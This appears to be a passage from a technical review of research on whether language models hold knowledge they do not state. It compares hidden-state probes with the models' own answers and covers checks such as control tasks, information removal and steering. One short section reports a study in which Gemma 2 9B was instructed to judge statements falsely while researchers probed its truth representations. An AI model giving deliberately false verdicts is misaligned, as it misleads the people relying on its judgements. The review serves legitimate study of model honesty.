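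Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found no useful gap on factual questions. They drew 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model score them with a version of P(True), and kept only the answers with high scores. They measured the gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus that of all the answers. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41% correctly, and filtering never raised this by as much as one percentage point. Filtering did raise accuracy on school mathematics problems, by about 5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that producing a fact depends only on having learned it, so judging it adds little.

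Davidson and colleagues reply that these models may have seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the best model got most of the answers wrong. The difference in method may matter more, because filtering can only select from answers the model has produced. A fact that the model would recognise but never produces therefore adds nothing to the gap. The model's own wrong answers also make the test harder.

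Small models may not benefit from checking answers, even where checking should be easier than producing them. On 4-by-4 sudokus, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26% but did not help the three smaller ones. *UQ* (2025) likewise reports that on hard questions, as models get stronger, they improve faster at validating answers than at producing them, although the model that produces the best answers is not always the best at judging them.

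The word "verification" can also cover methods that involve no judgement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition of the gap but selects answers by majority vote. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time, a vote over enough samples will nearly always pick the right one. The gap would then be almost 60 points, even though the model never evaluated an answer.

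Other studies found models that were better at answering than at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tested older models on 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly but correctly judged only 80% of other models' answers. GPT-3.5 scored 79% for answering and 62% for judging. Google's PaLM-2 scored higher for judging (70%) than for answering (66%), but it would have scored about 71% by calling every answer correct, because the three models it graded were right 79%, 88% and 46% of the time.

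PaLM-2 accepted 89% of the right answers to questions it had got wrong, but it also accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had got right. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that PaLM-2 can recognise right answers it fails to produce. For GPT-4 the figures were 78% and 20%, which is much better evidence of recognition, though the 78% comes from only 45 answers.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue more broadly that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand. They count a task as support for this claim if a model matches or beats people at producing answers but does worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. At least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met this condition on 10 of 13 language datasets, and both did on 7. A model can meet the condition and still be better at choosing than at producing, so the result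 doesn't rule out a generation-verification gap. West and colleagues also found that GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

More recent models are still inconsistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) had ten models produce something and then judge or solve it, scoring agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when the models gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from chance, when it rewrote multiple-choice questions to make "none of the above" correct and then tried to solve them. In such cases either step could be wrong, because the model may have rewritten the question incorrectly. High agreement didn't guarantee accuracy, since on clinical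 cases the more consistent models repeated more of the errors that physicians had confirmed.

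## Comparing hidden states with stated answers on factual questions

A model's hidden states may separate a correct answer from wrong ones even if the model, when asked, doesn't identify that answer as correct. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared internal and external scores on K, the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher.

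### The procedure

The test needs questions with one clear answer that a model can't easily guess. Gekhman and colleagues asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They left out professions, because a model can often guess right by naming a common one, and locations, because a city and a country could both be correct. They ended up with about 1,700 test questions per model.

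The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question, and their counts for the marriage questions work out to more than 200 different names per question. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Simple text matching would have missed between 60% and 81% of the correct answers, because models write the same name in many ways. After checking 1,080 labels by hand, the researchers estimated that the judge was right more than 99% of the time. That figure is high partly because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1 and most are easy to reject. On the manufacturer questions, about 9% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

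Next they trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions. To keep test answers out of the training data, they removed any question that appeared in both sets. They also made sure nobody named in a training question about marriage was the answer to a test question, since two questions can be about the same couple.

To score a candidate answer, they added it to the question as if the model had just written it, and gave the resulting hidden state to the probe. They trained one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on about 200 further questions. They then computed K for the probe and for the same three external scores as in the Volvo example.

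### Where in a response the signal is

These models answered with bare names, which left little choice about where to read the hidden state. In longer responses, a probe works best at the answer itself, as the example of Hartford showed. Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. They looked for the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the response is correct.

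On trivia answers from the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probe reached an AUC of 0.85 at these tokens. The best output-based score in the main comparison, the lowest logit among the same tokens, reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74. The probe's lead was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama, at 0.83 against 0.79.

A probe on Mistral's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. That state can't depend on which answer follows, so it can only show whether the model is likely to get the question right. Much of what a probe picks up could therefore be about the question more than the answer.

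The probes also transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUC was usually above 0.5 but rarely beat that of the output logits. These scores overstate transfer because they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUC of 0.4 became 0.6. Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) goes further and argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, which can also happen when the answer is false.

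### Ranking answers instead of classifying statements

A probe can raise its AUC, but not its K, by telling easy questions from hard ones. In an extreme case, a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses wrong on the other 50. A probe that detects only whether the model knows the subject would have an AUC of 1 on these 100 answers but a K of 0, because it would give every answer to the same question the same score. Success at classifying single statements may therefore show only that a probe can detect the model's uncertainty, while a high K is much harder to reach without information about the fact itself.

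The choice of training data matters for the same reason. If researchers train a probe on a model's ordinary answers, most of the right ones come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe can then do well by learning which questions the model knows, without learning to judge the answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, which they got by sampling at a temperature of 2 until the model made a mistake. They didn't test whether ordinary training would have produced a worse probe.

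Their probe could learn a different shortcut, which is to recognise answers to which the model assigns high probability. This is because the right answers in the training data are the model's own top choices, while the wrong ones come from very random sampling.

Invented false statements make this problem worse. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's early experiments and got nearly the same accuracy. But they point out that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras that fly. A probe could reject such a sentence just because the model would be unlikely to write it. Servedio and colleagues built datasets with more plausible errors, including answers the models had generated, and found that probes still had difficulty generalising to those answers.

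Ranking the right answer first doesn't fully establish that the model knows it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) separates truth signals that depend on the link between question and answer from signals that come from patterns in the generated answer alone. Models relied more on the second kind for obscure subjects, where they tended to lack the knowledge. A score could therefore be higher for the right answer partly because of these patterns. The right answer could also come first because the model can rule out all the others, though this is less plausible with 200 candidates than with four.

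### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, and each difference was statistically significant. The 40% average gap is relative to the best external score, so a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external score would be a 40% gap.

The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Because K can't exceed 1, a gap of 57% means Gemma's best external score was below 0.64 on at least one kind of question, when a random order would score about 0.5. A large gap can come as much from poor external scores as from a good probe.

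P(True) was the best external score in every case. It did particularly well for Llama, which explains why Llama's gap was small. If Gekhman and colleagues had used only the two scores based on answer probability, they would have reported considerably more hidden knowledge in Llama.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 4,000 labelled answers, while the models gave their P(True) verdicts without any examples. A prompt with worked examples, or a trained combination of the external scores, might narrow the gap. But the researchers tried only one simple kind of internal score, and a better one could widen it.

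### Right answers that a model never gives

For 56% of the questions, all of the model's samples were wrong, so the only correct candidate was the reference answer, which the researchers had added.

In 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong candidate. With 200 wrong candidates, a random order would put the right answer first about once in 200 questions, so chance can't explain the result.

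The stricter figure of 7.2% counts only questions where no sample was correct, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, and the probe ordered every pair correctly. The probability limit is lenient, since an answer with a 1% chance per draw would be missing from a set of 1,000 samples in only about one in 23,000 such sets. The Volvo B58 question doesn't meet these conditions because Gemma, though it never produced "Volvo Buses", did produce "Volvo", which was also correct.

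These cases are the best evidence in the study that the probe did more than recognise probable answers. An answer that never turns up in 1,000 samples has a very low probability, so a probe that had learned only to detect probable answers would have ranked it near the bottom. However, the added correct answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so a difference in style could have helped the probe.

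### Letting the probe choose the answer

A probe that ranks answers well should be able to pick a better answer than the one the model normally gives. Orgad and colleagues tested this with 30 answers per question, comparing the probe's choice with greedy decoding, a random choice among the 30 and a majority vote. The table shows how often each method chose correctly on trivia questions for the instruction-tuned Mistral, grouped by how the 30 answers were distributed.

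| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

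When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The probe picked "Blaenavon". When the most common answer is wrong, as it was here, a majority vote always fails, but the probe was right about half the time.

But nobody can sort questions into these rows without already knowing the right answers, so the probe has to choose on every question, and it rejects some right answers that the model gives most of the time. On questions that Mistral usually answered correctly, the probe did ten points worse than a majority vote. Overall, it beat voting by four points. With the base version of Mistral, however, the probe chose correctly on 62% of trivia questions and voting on 65%. Orgad and colleagues didn't let P(True) or any other output-based score choose among the answers, so the experiment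 doesn't establish hidden knowledge in the strict sense.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 samples per question and added the most probable answer as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Choice of answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
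| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer always included | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe improved accuracy over greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, the gain was almost 11 points, or 52%. The extra 8 points are close to the 9% of questions where the probe ranked a never-sampled answer first. Sampling alone can't achieve this larger gain, because someone has to supply the right answer, but it shows how much accuracy the models lose by never proposing answers that the probe would have chosen.

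Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, only one point. K depends on how many wrong answers score below the right one, while the gain depends only on which answer scores highest. If the right answer to a question scores above 240 of 250 wrong ones, K is 0.96, but the probe still selects one of the ten wrong answers that score higher. In the last row of the table, the samples contained a correct answer for 44% of questions, but the probe selected it in only about half of those cases. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were lucky guesses, which a probe would not be expected to score above wrong answers.

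P(True) is missing from this comparison too, although it was the strongest external score. Asking the model to judge each sample might have captured much of the 12%.

### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to limit the compute required. Studies from 2026 covered somewhat larger models but used different tests.

In the closest comparison, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the hidden state just before it. Across all of Qwen's trivia answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.83 for the model's stated numerical confidence. But when they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUC fell to 0.65 for Qwen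 and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

The probe was therefore poor at selecting answers. With 32 samples from Qwen per trivia question, the probe picked a correct answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote, although 87.9% of the questions had at least one correct sample. On Natural Questions, the majority vote did better, with 49.2% against the probe's 45.8%.

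This result is a reason not to treat a high overall AUC as evidence of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary answers to about 10,000 questions, which should teach a probe to separate questions more than answers. They also read the hidden state before the answer tokens, although Orgad and colleagues had found the strongest signal at the answer tokens themselves. To learn whether a 14-billion-parameter model has a gap like Gemma's, someone would have to train a probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions.

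Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Because OLMo 2's training data is public, they could pick out subjects that appeared in it exactly once. On four-option questions about these subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe that separated right from wrong answers scored 84%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68% correctly, and the probe again scored 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode rare facts they fail to express, and that this gap narrows as models get larger.

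The 30-point difference does not measure hidden knowledge, though, because a probe can detect that a chosen option is wrong without indicating which of the other three is right. Ye and colleagues say the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and they compare ranks across conditions instead. For example, on the most common subjects, the largest model answered 92% correctly and the probe scored only 72%, which can't mean that the model stated more than it knew. Adding five worked examples to the prompt also raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare subjects from 54% to 63%, so part of the shortfall depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

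Villuri and colleagues' results on logic puzzles also suggest that the gap shrinks as models get larger, since the probe's lead over the logit margin almost vanished in the 8-billion-parameter model. But size can't be the only factor, because Gemma was the largest of the three models Gekhman and colleagues tested and had the widest gap.

All these probes are applied to answers that the model has already written or that a researcher has supplied. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the right answer could be read from a model's hidden states when the model was about to give a wrong one. They applied a trained probe to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer appeared. The probe was tested on whether it ranked the first token of the right answer above up to eight alternatives, taken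 from answers to other questions of the same kind.

Ruscio and Thompson's probe of the hidden states found the right token in 27% to 31% of the cases where the model went on to prefer a wrong one. A control probe with randomly assigned labels succeeded in 10% to 15%, about what guessing among nine options would give. Two other methods of reading the hidden states each found the right token in a similar or larger share of the failures, but often in different ones, and all three methods found it in only 10% to 16%. The test covers just the first token, which several names can share, so a successful reading doesn't show that the hidden states contained the whole answer.

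## Checking what a probe result shows

A probe can outscore a model's answers even if the model hides nothing. The information the probe uses may also be available from the text of the answer or from the output scores, without access to the hidden states. It may also be present in the hidden states without affecting what the model writes.

### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic puzzles that Villuri and colleagues gave it, and they looked for the point at which the correct verdict was lost. They used an existing collection of 30 proof structures, each written out on 20 topics, which gave 600 sets of premises. For each set, they paired the valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Most edits negated the conclusion, but some only swapped two nouns, so that a module, rather than an application, builds successfully. They trained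 the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising proofs.

The probe's AUC of 0.964 was well above the 0.759 from a text-only baseline that counted the words a conclusion shared with its premises. On 73 invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones, the probe still reached 0.897. But some of its success came from spotting conclusions that were implausible on their own, since a probe reached 0.817 with the premises deleted from the input. The premises mattered most when the edit that made a conclusion invalid swapped who did what but left a natural sentence. In those cases, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

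The logit margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always said YES. The researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The cut-off was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if YES is at least 19 times as probable as NO, and it raised accuracy to 81%. Because they knew that half the conclusions were valid, they could also use the median margin as the cut-off, which gave the same result without labels.

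Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, 81.4%. The examples moved the mean margin to almost zero and mostly kept the conclusions in the same order. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning added computation as well as moving the margins.

The offset doesn't come only from post-training teaching the model to agree. Before post-training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4-billion-parameter version had almost none.

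A fitted cut-off would also help interpret the results in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026). Ding and Zhang asked eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 questions about imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on ordinary questions identified the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own Yes-or-No answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but revert to common sense when they reply.

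A model that consistently reverted to common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, but these models got about half right, which looks more like guessing or giving the same answer every time. Ding and Zhang checked that the right answers were balanced (47.5% were Yes), but this doesn't rule out constant answers, because a model that always said Yes would score 47.5%, which is within the range they report. Computing the AUC of the models' logit margins would show how much of this gap requires access to hidden states.

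### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

| Explanation | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the margin ranks well but the cut-off is in the wrong place | high | high | moving the cut-off |
| Concealed: the model computes the verdict but the margin doesn't reflect it | about 0.5 | high | reading or changing hidden states |
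| Absent: no verdict can be read from the hidden states | low | low | neither |

The logic puzzle results mostly reflect miscalibration and, to a small extent, concealed knowledge. Even in the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's (95.0% against 93.2%). The probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, but wrong on about 30 that the model judged correctly.

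To test whether their method would find a gap where there was none, the researchers built a task whose candidate answers give no clue to whether they are correct. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each wrong position is the right one for another path, so a probe given only the candidate gets an AUC of exactly 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both only slightly above chance.

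On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, the largest gap between the two in the study. Measured from 0.5, the margin captured less than half of what the probe did. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but most of it was not in the logits on this task, which had the strictest control against surface clues.

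Another failure doesn't fit any of the three categories. When the prompt asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC as low as 0.03. The margin ranked almost every pair backwards, so reversing the scores would have fixed the problem, but no choice of cut-off could.

Larger models can also compute a good margin but fail to state the correct verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% when it wrote its answers freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted cut-off to its margin gave 94.2%.

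### When the text gives the answer away

The puzzles required a one-word verdict, so the form of the answer couldn't reveal whether it was right, as it can when models write longer answers. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When correctness was judged by keywords, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. When two language models graded the answers more carefully, the text classifier led by 12 to 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The text classifier did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise.

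Grading can create a false signal. Keyword-based labels depend partly on wording, so a hidden state that tracks wording will predict them. The error carries over to new structures, so testing on unseen data doesn't expose it. Careful grading cut the share of conclusions counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

Even a probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers can rely on clues in the question. Here a classifier using four measures of difficulty, including number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe on new structures.

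Text features don't always perform as well as a probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) studied classifiers that screen text for unsafe content and tried to predict where they would disagree with the policy they were meant to enforce. Features based on short word sequences caught between 7% and 56% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, while the internal states caught between 29% and 81%. The internal states did better in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, by at least 21.6 points. Neither result predicts how a text baseline will do on another task, so researchers have to run one each time.

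### Whether a misplaced cut-off explains the factual gap

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions, because K depends only on how the answers to each question are ranked. Suppose a right answer has a margin of 3 and a wrong one a margin of 2. The model calls both "True". Subtracting 2.5 from each margin would correct the verdict on the wrong answer, but K would stay at 1 because the right answer would still rank higher.

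A bias that differs from one answer to another could still lower K. If a model scores famous names higher than obscure ones, a wrong but famous name may outrank the right one. A score that corrected for this could reduce the gap without using hidden states, much as the correction by Rodriguez and colleagues reduces the advantage of common wordings. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, and the only correction among them was for length. They also used the probability of "True" alone, which can rank answers differently from the margin between "True" and "False" if the model gives some probability to other words.

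A model's output contains far more than its scores for "Yes" and "No". In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object was present. They trained linear probes to predict the object's properties, either from hidden states or from the logits for the first word of the answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes using only the "Yes" and "No" logits identified the object's colour 14% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. Probes using the top 30 to 40 logits reached 84%, almost as high as the 85% from the best hidden state. With only the top 20 logits for each query, which some commercial services provide, accuracy was 48%.

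Some of these questions named the colour, but the logits also revealed properties that the questions never mentioned. It was harder to tell whether an object was metal or rubber. Probes were right 62% of the time using the top 30 to 40 logits and 84% using the best hidden state, compared with 50% for guessing.

The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external one. Taken literally, it would hardly ever apply to the last layer. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from the few thousand numbers in its last hidden state, so someone with all the logits could usually recover that state and rewrite any linear probe on it as a weighted sum of logits. The definition can apply to earlier layers, whose information may not reach the last one. It can also apply if researchers limit external scores to a few outputs.

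It is therefore still unclear whether Villuri and colleagues' conclusion extends to remembered facts. A fair test would be to train a classifier on the output logits, using the same labelled answers as the probe, and compare the classifier's K with the probe's.

### What the probe itself has learned

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

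A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network was nearly as accurate on labels with no meaning.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

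More recent controls test more directly for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce a right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for factual questions would shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the answers to each question.

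### Removing information to see whether the model needs it

Passing these checks shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the damage. They trained a linear probe with weights w and removed its direction from each hidden state h:

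h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w.

Removing the probe's direction makes its weighted sum w·h′ zero for every input. The researchers then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an older model that predicts words. In the setting below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed anything.

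| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, but BERT's last layer didn't need that information to predict words, though an earlier layer may have used it. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The even larger drop from removing grammatical relations is harder to interpret. It required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing almost any 738 would ruin its predictions.

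A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the objects influenced the final count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately, but changing the states there had no effect on the output. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use some piece of information.

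In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to judge statements falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of learned directions called features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's output was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's verdict on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6% of verdicts, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12% of verdicts changed by features on both lists and 8.5% by features only on the probe's list.

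On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 verdicts from True to False and only 4 from False to True, but did not improve accuracy.

Ding and Zhang also removed the direction that separated answers in their causal questions. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions, this nearly eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version, while removing a random direction had no effect. The model therefore seems to use this direction on ordinary questions. On the questions the models got wrong, however, pushing the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in the whole hidden state from an ordinary question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but the researchers did this near the end of the network, so it may simply have copied the other question's answer.

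### Steering towards the probe's answer

Steering adds or strengthens information instead of removing it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration with LLaMA-7B. It reported a 40-point difference between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. But the two accuracies come from different tasks, because the probe classified given answers as true or false. The dataset also has more false answers than true ones, so calling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time.

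They trained probes on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. The best head reached 83.3%. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in one setting) and, at every token the model wrote, shifted each head's output by

α σ θ,

where θ is a direction of length 1 pointing from false answers to true ones, σ is the usual spread of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. Their main score counted answers that were both true and informative, because a model can avoid falsehoods by always declining to comment. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

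Steering LLaMA itself along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers raised its score from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so the choice of direction mattered. Using the probe's own weights as the direction gave only 34.8%, so the direction that best separates two groups isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

In a separate comparison, steering scored 43.5%, while worked examples in the prompt, which require no access to hidden states, scored 49.5%. Steering also had little effect on which listed answer the model found most probable. For Alpaca, accuracy on that test rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. So part of the gain may have come from a more careful style of answering, and stronger steering also made the model decline to comment more often.

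Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, developed a more targeted method called KAPPA. They train one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. KAPPA then makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the second probe the same score as the first. For a single option, if the knowledge probe gives a score of k and the prediction probe, with weights w, gives p, the new hidden state is

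h′ = h + [(k − p) / (w·w)] w.

If k is 3, p is −1 and w·w is 4, KAPPA adds w once, which raises the prediction score by 4, from −1 to 3. The table shows accuracy when KAPPA changed six layers.

| Test and model | Before | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
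| Age stereotypes (BBQ), Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

On four tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the probe beat Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by at most 0.2 points, so KAPPA had almost nothing to correct. The large gaps came from questions about misconceptions and stereotypes, where a probe may learn which kind of answer the test counts as correct. On the BBQ stereotype tests, the right answer to about half the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases and the probes in 38% to 51%. Some of this difference may reflect Llama's tendency to give definite answers more than any facts it knows but doesn't state.

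Results on other formats and tests also suggest caution. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered TruthfulQA in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%. Probes trained on one test often failed to help on another, although they sometimes transferred between tests that require similar skills.

KAPPA's success shows that the prediction direction controls the model's choice. It is much weaker evidence about the knowledge direction, because KAPPA takes the knowledge probe's answer and writes it into the part of the hidden state that determines the output. Answers from any other source should also change the output if written there.

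### Effects that exist only during steering

Even an intervention along the probe's direction can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (x, y). The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output but is 0 for all of these statements.

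A researcher now takes the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and, in a run on a false statement, replaces the component along v with its value from a true statement. This adds (1, 1) to the hidden state, which changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because y is now 1, although the model never used y to separate true from false. The researcher could therefore mistake v for the model's representation of truth.

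To detect this, a researcher can split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, then copy over only the first part. In the example, that part is y. It is 0 for both statements, so copying it doesn't change the output, which shows that the whole direction's effect was artificial. If the first part alone has about the same effect as the whole direction, that is evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

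*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes some of the evidence that this happens in real models. It objects to using activation patterns to identify unused routes, because these patterns, like probes, can't establish cause and effect. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that evidence, and keeping the intervention small doesn't prevent it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a change of this kind is never larger than the natural difference between the two hidden states. In the example, the change has a length of about 1.4, while the true and false states are 2 apart.

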